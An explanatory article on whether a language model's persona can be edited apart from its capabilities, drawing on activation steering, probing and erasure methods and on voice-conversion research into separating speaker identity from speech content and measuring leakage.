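# Can a language model's persona be separated from its capabilities? Evidence from voice conversion and persona directions

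## What would it mean to separate persona from capability?

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Companies turn such a model into an assistant by training it further on dialogues in which a helpful character answers a user. That character's traits, manner and stated identity make up the model's *persona*. The model's *capability* is what it can do, such as recall a fact, reason through a problem or follow an instruction. Developers would often like to change the persona and leave capability alone, for example to make an assistant flatter users less but write code as well as before. Some researchers report that they can do this by editing the numbers inside the model while it runs. Judging such a report requires both evidence and a decision about what "separate" means, because the word covers at least four different claims.

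### Activations, directions, probes and steering

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. In the seven models that Srivastav tested in *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), the list has between 2,048 and 5,120 entries and passes through 16 to 64 layers. Each layer reads the vector, computes an update and adds it back. Engineers call the running total the *residual stream*, and its value at one layer for one token is an *activation*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, describe a layer in two steps:

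h′ = h + attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the incoming vector. The attention step brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a probability for each possible next token.

A single entry in that list seldom stands for anything a person could name. Interpretability researchers, who study what networks compute internally, therefore work with *directions*. A direction is a vector of the same length as the activation, and the dot product of the two (the sum of the products of their matching entries) measures how strongly some property is present. Researchers usually find a direction by running the model on texts that show the property and on texts that lack it, averaging the activations of each group, and subtracting one average from the other. The idea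 that properties lie along directions is a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues treat it as an approximation that works in some settings and fails in others. They also note that models may well represent more properties than a vector has entries. In that case the directions cannot all be at right angles, so pushing an activation along one also pushes it slightly along some of the others.

A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains on activations to find out which properties it can predict from them. *Steering* changes the activations. In its simplest form the researcher adds a multiple of a direction v while the model runs,

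h_steered = h + αv,

and leaves the model's weights as they were; the number α sets how hard to push. A well-known case, which Barez and colleagues use as their example, is refusal: a push along one difference of averages makes a model more or less likely to turn down a request.

### Persona and capability

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) notes that researchers use the word *persona* loosely. It defines a persona as the characteristics that persist across everything one speaker writes, such as traits, values and style. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has one persona, because persona and situation together predict the text.

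*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains where a model gets its personas. In the long first phase of training, the model learns to predict text by and about an enormous range of people, and doing this well requires learning something about how each of them talks and thinks. Later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues treat the character and the model as different things, as a character in a novel differs from the novelist. But they also point out that the first phase teaches the facts, arithmetic and rules of chess that prediction requires. Both kinds of learning are therefore stored in the same set of weights, and the training process does not explicitly separate them.

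Activations show structure that looks like persona. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three models play 275 roles, and the main directions of variation between roles accounted for 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations during ordinary chats. They suppose that the rest probably holds the content and syntax of the reply. That is a natural guess, but the figure measures only how much of the variance lies along the role directions and does not show what else besides persona varies along them.

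Researchers usually measure capability with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. If a model scores lower after an edit, it may have lost the ability, or it may still have the ability but not display it, because in its new persona it declines to answer or answers in a format that the scoring program rejects. Srivastav steered a model from English into Chinese and gave it 200 science questions. To account for this problem, the paper reports accuracy both over all the questions and over only the answers in a valid format.

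### Why voice conversion is a useful comparison

Speech engineers have worked for years on a similar problem called *voice conversion*, which makes a recording of one person sound like another person saying the same words. *Reimagining Speech* (Bargum, Serafin and Erkut, 2023) reviews 123 papers on it from 2017 to 2023. It describes speech in terms of *factors*, the underlying sources of variation in a signal. These are the words and sentence structure, the prosody (intonation, stress and rhythm), and the qualities such as timbre that make a voice recognisable. Most systems extract the words and the speaker separately, swap in the target speaker, and rebuild the sound. The ideal is full *disentanglement*, or *factorisation*, in which each part carries only one factor.

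In this comparison, the speaker corresponds to the persona and the words to capability. The comparison is useful because speech researchers can test whether the two were separated. A transcript shows whether the words survived, and a speaker-recognition system shows whether the old voice did too. If it did, there is *leakage*, which means that information about one factor remains in the part meant for another, or that editing one factor changes another. Leakage can be large even in convincing impersonations. In *Expose Your Disguise*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a system to identify the original speaker from the converted audio, and its accuracy reached up to 90.99% in tests on seven conversion methods.

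Some voice conversion methods also resemble methods for changing a language model's persona. *LinearVC* (2025) converts voices by applying linear maps to a speech network's activations, which is similar to adding a direction to a language model's activations. One variant separates out a content part, and when that part has more than about 200 dimensions, traces of the original speaker probably leak into it.

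One weakness of the analogy is that anyone can compare the words of two recordings syllable by syllable, while a capability can be measured only over many questions. Srivastav's experiment, which switches a model's output from English to Chinese while keeping the meaning, falls somewhere in between and is about as close as text comes to voice conversion.

### Four claims that "separate" can make

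Calling persona and capability separate may mean only that probes can read them from different parts of the representation, which we call *separate readout*. This is the easiest claim to test, but it establishes only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can carry leftovers from earlier processing, which later layers may never use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) also warns that what a probe reads need not drive behaviour.

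*Selective erasure* asks for more. Remove the persona from the activations, and the ability must survive. Elazar and colleagues built a test around erasure in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). In its basic step, a researcher trains a probe for some property, takes the probe's direction w, and subtracts from each activation whatever lies along w:

h_erased = h − (h·w / w·w) w

The researcher then measures the model's performance. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) lists the checks that would show a model relies on the property. The property must be present before it is removed. Removing it must lower performance, and by more than removing an equal amount of random information does. Restoring the property must then recover most of the lost performance.

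Evidence for separation would be no drop in performance after the erasure, which is harder to interpret than a drop. A model may hold the same information in several places or compute its answer by another route, so unchanged performance does not prove that the erased part was unused. The erasure can also be incomplete or remove other information. For this reason, *Eta-WavLM* (2025), a method for removing speaker identity from speech features, needed two tests. A classifier tested whether the speaker could still be identified, and a voice conversion task tested whether the words were preserved, which the classifier could not show.

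Separation could also mean *independent editing*, where changing the persona leaves every behaviour that depends on capability unchanged. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) state this condition mathematically in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They call two concepts *causally separable* when every combination of their values makes sense. Language and gender qualify, since English and French each have words for both a king and a queen. The odds that a model outputs "king" rather than "roi" depend on the dot product of its final activation with a read-out vector, which is the difference between the vectors it stores for the two words. An edit to the activation leaves those odds unchanged only if the edit's dot product with the read-out vector is zero.

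In Srivastav's language-switching work, pushing one small model along the language direction produced text in which 99.4% of the characters were Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a push of the same size in a random direction. Moderate pushes in suitable layers could preserve both meaning and test performance, but stronger or badly placed ones caused drift in meaning, repetition and answers in unusable formats. So whether an edit leaves the model's other abilities intact can depend on its strength.

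*Statistical independence* is a property of the texts, not of the network. It holds if knowing who is speaking doesn't help a reader predict how good the answer will be. It surely doesn't hold for natural text, because people who write like physicists tend to be better at physics than people who write like pirates. But causal separability doesn't require statistical independence. Park and colleagues note that two concepts can vary freely and still be correlated in ordinary writing. As a result, they point out, if French text were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could also pick up maleness.

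### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a model's activations have only two entries, x and y, and each question it answers has one right and one wrong answer. The entry x is 1 when the model plays an assistant and −1 when it plays a jester. The entry y is 2 when earlier layers have retrieved the correct fact and −2 when they have retrieved a wrong one. All four combinations are equally common, so x and y are statistically independent. Separate readout also holds perfectly, because a probe can always identify the persona from x alone and whether the retrieved fact is correct from y alone.

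But the next layer uses both entries. It computes a score s = x + y and gives the right answer with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The table shows the effects of three edits on an assistant at (1, 2), which has retrieved the correct fact.

| Edit added | Resulting activation | Score s | Chance of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 2) | 3 | 95% |
| (−2, 0) | (−1, 2) | 1 | 73% |
| (−4, 0) | (−3, 2) | −1 | 27% |
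| (−2, 2) | (−1, 4) | 3 | 95% |

Adding (−2, 0) turns the assistant into a jester. Neither probe detects any other change, since y is still 2. But independent editing has failed, because the chance of a right answer falls from 95% to 73%. With twice that vector added, the model usually answers wrongly, and the fact probe's reading still doesn't change.

An erasure test might not have revealed the problem. Setting x to zero everywhere makes the score equal to y, so the likelier answer is right in exactly the same cases as before, and a benchmark that counts only the likelier answer would show no loss.

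The edit (−2, 0) lowers the score because its dot product with the read-out vector, (1, 1), is −2. The edit (−2, 2) also makes a jester, but its dot product with the read-out vector is zero, so it meets the condition that Park and colleagues set, and the score stays at 3. It keeps the score constant by changing the entry that the fact probe reads. Nobody could have found that edit from the accuracy of the two probes. Finding it requires knowing what the next layer adds up, and a real model has many read-outs, most of them behind further layers that do more than add. Park and colleagues proved their result for the final step from activation to word, whereas Lu and colleagues, for instance, steer at a middle layer.

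### The claim that matters for safe editing

Separate readout is enough for a monitor that only has to detect when a model slips out of character. A developer who wants to change the character needs independent editing, which means the edited model must perform as well as the original across the full range of users' tasks, at the edit strength needed to produce the new persona. Statistical independence is not required, but its absence makes editing harder, because the difference between two personas' averages will include any difference in skill between their texts. When Lu and colleagues report that they can hold a model near its usual persona "without degrading capabilities", they are claiming independent editing, which only tests on the edited model can support.

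Theory alone does not establish whether persona can be separated from capability. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) traces the ideal of lossless and safe steering to causal separability, an assumption about the concepts involved. Language and gender satisfy this assumption, but persona and capability may not, or may do so only for some personas. An incompetent character who does flawless work is arguably no longer the same character, so it is unclear what it would mean to give a model that persona while leaving its capability untouched.

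## How do voice conversion systems split speech into parts?

The most direct way to build a voice converter is to record two people reading the same sentences and train a network to turn one recording into the other. Such pairs are scarce, so most systems learn from unpaired recordings by *self-reconstruction*. An encoder compresses a recording into a code, a decoder rebuilds the recording from the code, and training reduces the difference between the original and the rebuilt version. This objective alone doesn't make the network separate the speaker from the words, because an encoder that copied its whole input into the code would allow perfect reconstruction. Designers therefore have to use what they already know about speech to add a constraint that makes separating the two the best way to rebuild the recording.

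Most of these systems work on *spectrograms*, which record how much energy the sound has at each frequency in each short frame of time.

### A bottleneck of the right width

The AutoVC system, introduced in *AUTOVC* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), uses one encoder for the speaker's identity and another for the content of the speech. The speaker encoder turns recordings of a person into a *speaker embedding*, a vector of 256 numbers that summarises the voice. It was trained beforehand on 3,549 speakers, so that recordings of one person produce similar vectors and recordings of different people produce different ones. The content encoder reads the spectrogram together with the embedding and outputs a much smaller code. A decoder then rebuilds the spectrogram from the code and the embedding. The embedding already gives the decoder the speaker's identity, and the code is made too small to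 hold it as well.

During training the code and the embedding come from the same person. The content encoder E and the decoder learn by reducing

L = average of ‖X̂ − X‖² + λ · average of ‖E(X̂) − E(X)‖₁

where X is the original spectrogram and X̂ the rebuilt one. The first term penalises errors in the sound. The second penalises a rebuilt recording whose code differs from the original's, and λ sets its weight. To convert a voice, a user keeps the code of the source recording and swaps in another person's embedding.

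The code leaves out the speaker because its size is limited, not because the loss has a term for removing the speaker. The decoder already receives the speaker through the embedding, so encoding the speaker again doesn't improve the reconstruction, but encoding the words does. A wide code has space for both, so the speaker stays in, and a code that is too narrow also loses some of the words.

Qian and colleagues proved that a code of the right size can give ideal conversion, under assumptions that real speech meets only roughly:

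- The speaker embedding is identical for all recordings of one person and different for any two people.
- Speech has stable statistics over time, each frame depends only on a fixed number of earlier frames, and the possible frames are finite in number.
- Every speaker's speech carries the same amount of information.
- The size of the code matches the information that remains once the speaker is known, plus a margin that grows more slowly than the recording.

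The set-up also makes the words and prosody statistically independent of the speaker. If these conditions hold, then as recordings get longer, there is an encoder and a decoder whose loss goes to zero and whose converted speech has the same distribution as the target speaker's own speech. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find them.

To test the idea, the team trained two more versions with the wrong width, then trained a classifier to identify the speaker from the code. The spectrogram has 5,000 numbers per second.

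| Code | Numbers per second | Reconstruction error | Speaker identified from code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | 16 | 34.6 | 7.5% |
| AutoVC | 125 | 8.59 | 12.0% |
| Too wide | 4,000 | 3.85 | 70.5% |

There were 40 speakers, so random guessing would be right 2.5% of the time. The middle row is clearly a good compromise, but its reconstruction error is still more than twice that of the wide version, and the classifier's accuracy is still almost five times chance. These comparisons are imperfect because the team scored the classifier on the training recordings, where it may have partly memorised the answers, and also set λ to zero for the wide version, so width was not the only thing that changed.

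AutoVC's outside knowledge comes from a speaker embedding, which was trained on thousands of recordings labelled by speaker. AutoVC leaves everything else, including the words, pitch and rhythm, mixed together in its "content" code.

### Pitch and rhythm without labels

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Unsupervised Speech Decomposition via Triple Information Bottleneck* that pitch and rhythm are harder to separate out than timbre. A speaker label contains almost all the information about timbre, so a system can in effect subtract timbre from the recording. Rhythm has no comparable label unless someone transcribes the speech and marks the length of each syllable. Software can extract a pitch contour automatically, but the length of each voiced stretch in the contour also reveals the rhythm, and the overall range reveals something about the speaker, since women tend to have higher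 voices than men.

SpeechSplit removes differences in speakers' pitch range by rescaling every pitch contour to the same mean and variance. This assumes that a speaker's identity affects pitch only by shifting and stretching it. To disrupt rhythm, SpeechSplit uses *random resampling*, which cuts a recording into pieces of random length and stretches or squeezes each piece by a random amount. The words remain recognisable, but the original timing is partly lost.

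SpeechSplit has three encoders: the rhythm encoder receives the intact spectrogram, the content encoder receives a randomly resampled spectrogram, and the pitch encoder receives a randomly resampled, rescaled pitch contour. The decoder receives the speaker label and the outputs of all three encoders. Again, the only training objective is accurate reconstruction.

This design should separate the factors because, as Qian and colleagues put it, a network with a bottleneck gives priority to information that no other channel can provide. Only the rhythm encoder receives the full timing, so the timing has to pass through its code, which is so narrow that it has little room for anything else. The words must then pass through the content encoder, because a pitch contour does not contain them. That leaves pitch for the pitch encoder. The speaker label supplies the timbre, so none of the codes has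 to carry it.

The proof in the SpeechSplit paper requires content, rhythm, pitch and speaker to be independent, and each code to have exactly the capacity its factor needs. The paper describes these conditions as stringent and possibly unmet in practice, so it relies on experiments. SpeechSplit was trained on 20 speakers with about 15 minutes of speech each, and listeners judged whether a converted recording sounded more like the source or the target in pitch, rhythm or timbre. They mostly chose the target for the factor that the system had converted and the source for the others. Conversion reduced quality, which listeners rated on a five-point scale at 4.65 for the original recordings, between 3.21 and 3.79 for conversions of a single factor, and 2.79 for conversions of all three.

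The system failed as predicted when its bottlenecks were too wide. With a wide rhythm encoder, the whole recording passed through the rhythm code, so converting "rhythm" also converted everything else, and converting pitch or timbre had no effect.

In another experiment, the team combined the words "Please call Stella" with the rhythm of "And we will go meet her Wednesday", and the output stretched "please" to fill the time of "and we will". But when they set the rhythm encoder's input to zero, the output was blank. The rhythm code seems to provide the slots where the decoder places the words, so deleting the rhythm deletes the words too. An erasure test alone would have suggested that rhythm and content were inseparable, even though one rhythm could be swapped for another.

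SpeechSplit's rhythm code evidently carried some of the words as well. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Learning Disentangled Speech Representations for Robust Multi-factor Voice Conversion*, reimplemented SpeechSplit and converted only the rhythm between recordings of different sentences. They heard words from the recording that was supposed to supply only the rhythm, and a speech recogniser's word error rate on the converted speech was 43.92%. The rate fell to 28.89% when they restricted the rhythm code to discrete values. Some of the remaining error may come from fitting a sentence to a rhythm that doesn't suit it, and the test covered only 20 pairs.

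### Training against a classifier

A bottleneck removes the speaker only indirectly. *Adversarial* training does so explicitly, by adding a classifier that tries to identify the speaker from the code, and training the encoder to make it fail. Chou, Yeh and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-target Voice Conversion without Parallel Data by Adversarially Learning Disentangled Audio Representations*, trained their encoder to reduce

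L = L_rec − λ L_cls

where L_rec is the reconstruction error and L_cls is the classifier's error. The classifier learns to make L_cls small, and the minus sign pushes the encoder to make it large. Engineers often implement the minus sign as a *gradient reversal layer*, which passes numbers forward unchanged and flips the sign of the training signal on its way back.

The two goals conflict, which makes training difficult. Chou and colleagues found that the encoder and decoder reconstructed speech poorly if the penalty applied from the start, so they raised λ gradually over the first 50,000 training steps. They then trained a new classifier on the finished codes. It identified the speaker 91.6% of the time when the encoder had been trained without the adversary, and 45.1% when it had been trained with it. They took this as proof of success, but random guessing among the 20 speakers would be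 right only 5% of the time, so the codes still contained a great deal of speaker information. The encoder had learned to lower the original classifier's accuracy, which does not guarantee that a new classifier will do badly too.

AutoVC reports 14.2% on a similar test with the same 20 speakers, and presents this as evidence that a well-chosen bottleneck works better than an adversary. I would not put much weight on the size of the gap, because the two papers used different classifier designs.

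Wang, Li and colleagues built a system on top of SpeechSplit that extends the adversary from one factor to four. At each step, the system hides one of the codes for content, timbre, rhythm and pitch, and trains a network to predict it from the other three. A reversed gradient trains the encoders to make the prediction fail. Listeners rated the system's speech quality at 3.30, compared with 2.79 for SpeechSplit. However, the system also included the discrete rhythm code, which was the only component tested separately, so the results do not show how much the adversary contributed.

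Both systems need speaker labels. Chou and colleagues' system leaves prosody and much of the speaker information in the same code as the words. The four-factor version still transferred timbre less reliably when it converted other factors at the same time.

### Discrete codes and a penalty on shared information

*VQMIVC* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2021) splits speech without using speaker labels or transcripts. It uses *vector quantisation*, which replaces each vector in the content code with the nearest entry in a learned list of 512 entries. With one entry every 20 milliseconds, the content code can carry at most 450 bits per second, which is too little for fine acoustic detail.

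They also trained the content encoder to pick out the correct code for a point up to six steps ahead from a set of candidates. The wrong candidates came from the same recording, and so the same speaker, which meant that recognising the voice would not have helped. A second encoder summarises the whole recording in one speaker vector. Ordinary software extracts the pitch, which they rescaled for each recording.

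The remaining ingredient is a penalty on *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one variable reveals about another. For two codes u and v it is

I(u; v) = KL( P(u, v) ‖ P(u)P(v) )

where KL measures how far the joint distribution lies from what it would be if the codes were independent. It is zero only if they are. Nobody can compute it exactly for codes like these, so the team trained a helper network to predict u from v and compared its predictions on true pairs with those on mismatched pairs. The better it does on the true pairs, the larger the penalty. Like an adversary, the estimate is only as good as the helper network.

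The most informative test rebuilt each recording twice, once with its own speaker vector and once with a vector from another recording of the same person. If speaker vectors contain only information about the speaker, swapping them should make no difference. Without the penalty, the swap raised the word error rate from 32.1% to 59.9%, because the speaker vector also contained some information about the words. With the penalty at the chosen strength, the swap raised the rate only from 24.9% to 25.9%. In conversions to other speakers, the penalty reduced the word error rate from 62.1% to 29.3%, but recognisers got only 9.0% of words wrong on the source recordings.

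The penalty had much less effect on the speaker information in the content code. A classifier identified the speaker from that code 9.7% of the time without the penalty and 9.4% with it, presumably because quantisation had already removed most of the speaker information it could. So the damage came from words in the speaker's part, and testing only for speaker information in the content code would have missed it. The equivalent in a language model would be a persona direction that carries part of a skill.

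VQMIVC's outside knowledge is built into its structure. Its design assumes that the speaker stays constant through a recording while the sounds change quickly, and that rescaled pitch contains no information about the speaker. In *MF-Speech*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2025) dispute the second assumption. They argue that some of the source speaker's timbre remains because pitch and timbre are inherently entangled.

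### Training on altered voices

Another approach is to train a network to give the same output for the same words spoken in different voices. Engineers can create such examples artificially if they know which changes affect the voice but not the words.

*ContentVec* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) applies this to HuBERT, a speech network that learns without transcripts. HuBERT's training hides stretches of a recording and has the network predict a cluster label for each hidden frame. The resulting features are useful for recognising words, but they can also be used to identify speakers with up to 81.4% accuracy. ContentVec changes the training in three places.

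The first change is to use labels that contain little information about the original speakers. To make them, the team used an existing voice converter to turn 960 hours of speech into one man's voice, ran the converted speech through HuBERT, and sorted the features into 100 clusters.

They also made two altered copies of each recording, scaling the pitch and the *formants* (the resonances of the vocal tract) by random factors of up to 1.4 in either direction. Listeners recognise a vowel largely by the ratios between its formants, so scaling them all by the same factor changes the voice but should keep the vowel. A further term in the loss trains the network to give the two copies similar features at the same moment and different features at different moments. If the term rewarded only similarity, the network could satisfy it by giving every frame the same features.

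Finally, the part of the network that predicts the labels receives a speaker embedding. As in AutoVC, the embedding can supply any speaker information left in the labels, so the features do not need to contain it.

Speaker identification from the features fell by as much as 36% compared with a HuBERT that had received the same extra round of training. The word error rate also fell, from 6.5% to 5.7%, and the error in telling similar speech sounds apart across speakers fell from 7.20 to 6.32. This is the best evidence among these systems that removing one factor can improve the other. But performance at finding a spoken query in recordings dropped, and Qian and colleagues acknowledge a slight loss of content.

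Accent also became harder to identify. Whether accent is removed with the speaker or kept with the words depends on what the alterations and the converter happen to change during training. Someone who wanted to keep accents would count the same result as leakage.

ContentVec depends on a labelled speaker embedding, phonetics, and above all a voice converter that already works. With a poorly trained converter, the cross-speaker error rose to 7.78, worse than the 6.92 without any converter.

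### Emotion and separate streams of tokens

*Expressive* voice conversion copies the target's emotion as well as their voice. This makes the split harder because the system must remove both the source's timbre and manner of speaking. In *Towards Better Disentanglement in Non-Autoregressive Zero-Shot Expressive Voice Conversion*, Akti, Nguyen and Waibel (2025) represented the content with discrete units from a multilingual version of HuBERT and compared them with continuous features from another speech network.

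They measured leakage with a speaker-verification model that compared the output with both the source and the target. Its *equal error rate* is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common, and here a lower figure means the output resembles the target more reliably than the source. The discrete units reduced it from 16.5% to 9.3% but raised the word error rate from 5.21% to 9.51%. As with AutoVC six years earlier, a narrower channel removed more of the source speaker's voice but also lost some of the words.

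Words leaked into the style vector here too. To fix this, Akti and colleagues processed the content with style settings partly borrowed from other, randomly chosen recordings, so that the content code could not rely on its own recording's style. This step lowered the word error rate from 10.45% to 9.25% on a test set where source and target said the same sentence, and from 19.83% to 9.51% on one where they said different sentences. The system still keeps identity and emotion in a single style vector, so a user cannot take the voice from one person and the mood from another.

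MF-Speech separates speech into content, timbre and emotion streams, using a dataset with emotion labels. It combines quantisation, a mutual-information penalty and a separate training signal for each stream. When Yu and colleagues removed the separate signals, the timbre and emotion codes overlapped badly. They concluded that penalising shared information is not enough, and that each stream also needs a training signal that makes it encode its own factor. A classifier could predict emotion from the timbre codes 26% of the time, compared with 54% to 59% for three earlier systems. The separation was less successful for the emotion codes, which revealed the speaker 25% of the time, more often than those of two of the earlier systems.

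Much of this work now uses *neural codecs*, which compress speech into discrete tokens that a language model can generate. FACodec uses separate tokens for prosody, content and acoustic detail. As *Objective Evaluation of Prosody and Intelligibility in Speech Synthesis* (2025) describes, FACodec's prosody tokens are trained to predict a rescaled pitch contour, while adversarial training limits how much they encode about which speech sound is present. As a result, the tokens mainly encode pitch, which is only one part of prosody. *Exploring Disentangled Neural Speech Codecs from Self-Supervised Representations* (Aihara, Masuyama and colleagues, 2026) describes a codec built on clustered self-supervised features, which isolate the speech sounds. The codec reconstructed speech as well as codecs that are not designed to separate the factors, and matched conventional methods at voice conversion.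 So a split need not reduce sound quality much, provided the other streams carry whatever the clusters leave out.

### Prosody as what is left over

All of these designs either treat prosody as a separate factor or leave it in with the words. A newer design, *MSR-Codec* (2025), defines prosody by subtraction. It first encodes what is said and who says it, then uses the difference between that encoding and a fuller encoding of the speech as its prosody stream. It then trains this stream to predict pitch and energy, so its designers still specify in advance what prosody consists of.

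In *ProsoCodec*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) drop that requirement. They argue that prosody can't be cleanly swapped between speakers because it depends on both the words and the speaker, and that forcing it to be independent of the speaker loses expressive detail. Their encoder and decoder therefore both receive a speaker embedding and a transcript from a speech recogniser. The encoder turns the recording into only 12.5 tokens per second, each with 4,096 possible values, or 150 bits per second. The transcript and embedding already supply the words and the general sound of the voice, so the tokens are best used to describe how the speaker said the sentence on that occasion.

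Two further design choices help the tokens capture prosody. The encoder receives only the low frequencies, which carry most of the cues to prosody. During part of the training, the decoder receives a sample of the speaker's voice from a different recording, so that it learns to follow the tokens rather than copy the sample's manner of speaking.

ProsoCodec converts a voice by encoding the source recording with the source speaker's embedding, then decoding the resulting tokens with the source transcript and the target speaker's embedding and voice sample. Compared with six earlier systems, it had the lowest word error rate (4.5%, against 4.8% to 9.2%), followed the source's pitch most closely, and produced speech least similar to the source speaker's voice. Listeners rated it about as natural as the best earlier system.

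The words now reach the output almost entirely through the transcript. In a test that removed components one after another, the final step, removing the transcript, raised the word error rate from 6.8% to 86.6%. The system doesn't have to separate the words from the sound itself, because it gets them from a recogniser already trained to do that.

Designers must still choose how many tokens the system can use. Choi and colleagues trained versions with different token budgets and converted the same test recordings with each. One version had no tokens, which amounts to reading the transcript aloud in the target's voice. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, the source and target speakers' own recordings scored 0.08 against each other.

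| Bits per second | Word error rate | Similarity to target | Similarity to source | Pitch error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 4.49% | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 150 | 4.68% | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| 75 | 6.17% | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| 0 | 6.04% | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.48 |

When the prosody tokens have more bits, the converted speech matches the source's pitch more closely, but it also keeps more of the source speaker's voice. This happens because prosody is defined as whatever remains after the other parts are accounted for. One embedding per recording cannot describe everything about a voice, so the remainder also includes vocal details the embedding misses, and the tokens encode some of them when they have enough bits.

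## How is leakage between the parts measured, and what do stronger tests find?

A speaker-recognition model produced the similarity scores for ProsoCodec, and a better model might have detected more of the source speaker's voice in the same recordings. All measures of leakage depend on the test. Some tests use the finished sound and others use the codes inside the system, so one test may detect leakage that another misses.

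### Listening tests and similarity scores

In a listening test, people rate converted recordings for naturalness or likeness to a reference. Wang and colleagues had twenty listeners rate eight conversions from each system, scoring timbre, prosody and sound quality separately. A good score shows that the conversion convinces people, but it doesn't rule out traces of the source speaker's voice, because listeners compare the result with the target and a trained network can pick up cues that people don't notice.

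A speaker-recognition network can score similarity in place of listeners. It turns each recording into an embedding, and the score is usually the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is close to 1 for similar voices. *ACE-VC* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2023) paired converted recordings with real ones and computed the equal error rate (EER) of a recogniser identifying the target speaker. A low rate is good here because it means the recogniser accepts the converted voice as the target's. For speakers who were not in the converter's training data, the rate was 8.4% for ACE-VC and 36.3% for AutoVC, compared with 4.2% for real recordings.

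These figures measure how close the output is to the target voice, but an output can be close to the target and still carry traces of the source. Different speakers can also have fairly high similarity scores. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the highest similarity between recordings of the same speaker was 0.74 with SpeechSplit and 0.80 with their own system, but with each system some pairs of different speakers scored above 0.6.

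### Testing one code at a time

A classifier trained on the content code tests for the speaker before the decoder has had a chance to hide anything. ACE-VC derives its content code and its speaker embedding from the same network. To keep the speaker out of the content code, Hussain and colleagues made a pitch-shifted copy of each recording and added a term to the training loss,

L = 1 − cos(z, z′),

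where z and z′ are the content codes of the original and the copy. The term is zero when the two codes point in the same direction.

They then trained classifiers to recognise 40 speakers and tested them on five new recordings of each. Classifiers using the speaker embedding were right 97.5% of the time. Those using the content code were right 62.5% of the time without the extra term and 37.5% with it, while the character error rate stayed at 2.9%. The lower figure is still fifteen times the 2.5% expected from guessing, though Hussain and colleagues describe the removal of speaker information as effective. The extra term trains the network to ignore shifts in pitch, but a classifier can still use other differences between voices.

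A classifier on the content code can't detect leakage in the other direction, such as the words that VQMIVC's designers found in their speaker vectors, or words in a code meant for rhythm. Wang and colleagues' rhythm-only conversions do test for words in the rhythm code, but the word error rate counts garbled words as well as leaked ones. Counting how many of the wrong words occur in the sentence that supplied the rhythm would isolate the leakage.

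Wang and colleagues also set the content code to zero and examined the decoder's output from the remaining codes. The resonances that distinguish speech sounds were more blurred with their full system than with SpeechSplit, which suggests that the remaining codes carried less information about the words. They judged this by eye from one sentence, so it adds only a little support to the word error rates.

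### Comparing probes on the intended and unintended parts

A single classifier score is hard to interpret without knowing how well the same classifier does on the part that is supposed to carry the factor. Grundhuber and Habets (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Reconstruction*, therefore train identical probes on both parts and take the difference. For a factor k,

Δ_k = M(k, intended part) − M(k, unintended part),

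where M is the probe's accuracy or, for a continuous quantity, the correlation between its predictions and the true values.

They applied this to a neural codec that splits each recording into a speech part, for the words and the speaker, and an acoustic part, for the sound of the room. Swapping the acoustic parts of two recordings can make a speaker sound as if they were in a different room. *Acoustic Teleportation via Disentangled Neural Audio Codec Representations* (Grundhuber, Halimeh and Habets, 2025) had earlier presented this codec as effectively disentangled, based on a two-dimensional map of the codes in which the acoustic parts clustered by room and the speech parts by speaker. Such a map shows the most prominent pattern in each part, so a weaker trace of the other factor can be present without changing the clusters.

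The probes found such traces. With 100 speakers and each part quantised with eight levels of codes, a probe identified the speaker 83.1% of the time from the speech part and 26.3% of the time from the acoustic part. Grundhuber and Habets conclude that speaker identity is "effectively confined" to the speech part. That seems too strong, since 26.3% is well above the 1% expected from guessing. The gap between the two scores is 56.8 points, compared with 40.8 without quantisation. Scores of 57.8% and 1% would produce the same gap, and in that case speaker identity really would be confined to the speech part, so both scores need to be reported along with the gap.

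Room acoustics leaked much more. Reverberation time, how long a sound takes to die away, was meant to be in the acoustic part. The probe's predictions from that part correlated with the true values at about 0.9, but its predictions from the speech part still correlated at above 0.75. Grundhuber and Habets attribute the greater leakage of room information to the training. When the codec swaps acoustic parts between speakers, any speaker information in the acoustic part spoils the result, so training removes it. Room information in the speech part doesn't spoil the result, because the decoder can learn to ignore it and take the room from the acoustic part.

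This is also why output quality can't reliably reveal leakage. If the decoder doesn't use the misplaced information, the swapped recording still sounds right. One version of the codec, trained to remove reverberation but not to swap rooms, scored competitively on quality even though there was no detectable separation between the parts. Another version had lower quality, but its codes carried more information about the room.

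### How much of the source speaker survives a conversion?

Wellington, Liu and Yamagishi (2024), in *Quantifying Source Speaker Leakage in One-to-One Voice Conversion*, measured leakage in the finished sound. Their converter takes content features and pitch from the source and a speaker embedding from the target. They compared three sets of cosine similarities:

- B, between the target and the source, before any conversion
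- R, between the converted speech and the source
- G, between the converted speech and the target

If nothing leaks, the converted speech should be no more like the source than the target already was, so R should match B. If much leaks, the converted speech resembles the source about as closely as it resembles the target, and R moves towards G. To compare the sets, the team used the *earth mover's distance*, the least work needed to reshape one histogram into another, and took the ratio

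L = EMD(B, G) / EMD(R, G).

A value near 1 means no measurable leakage, and higher values mean more leakage. A value below 1 means the converted speech is less like the source than the target was.

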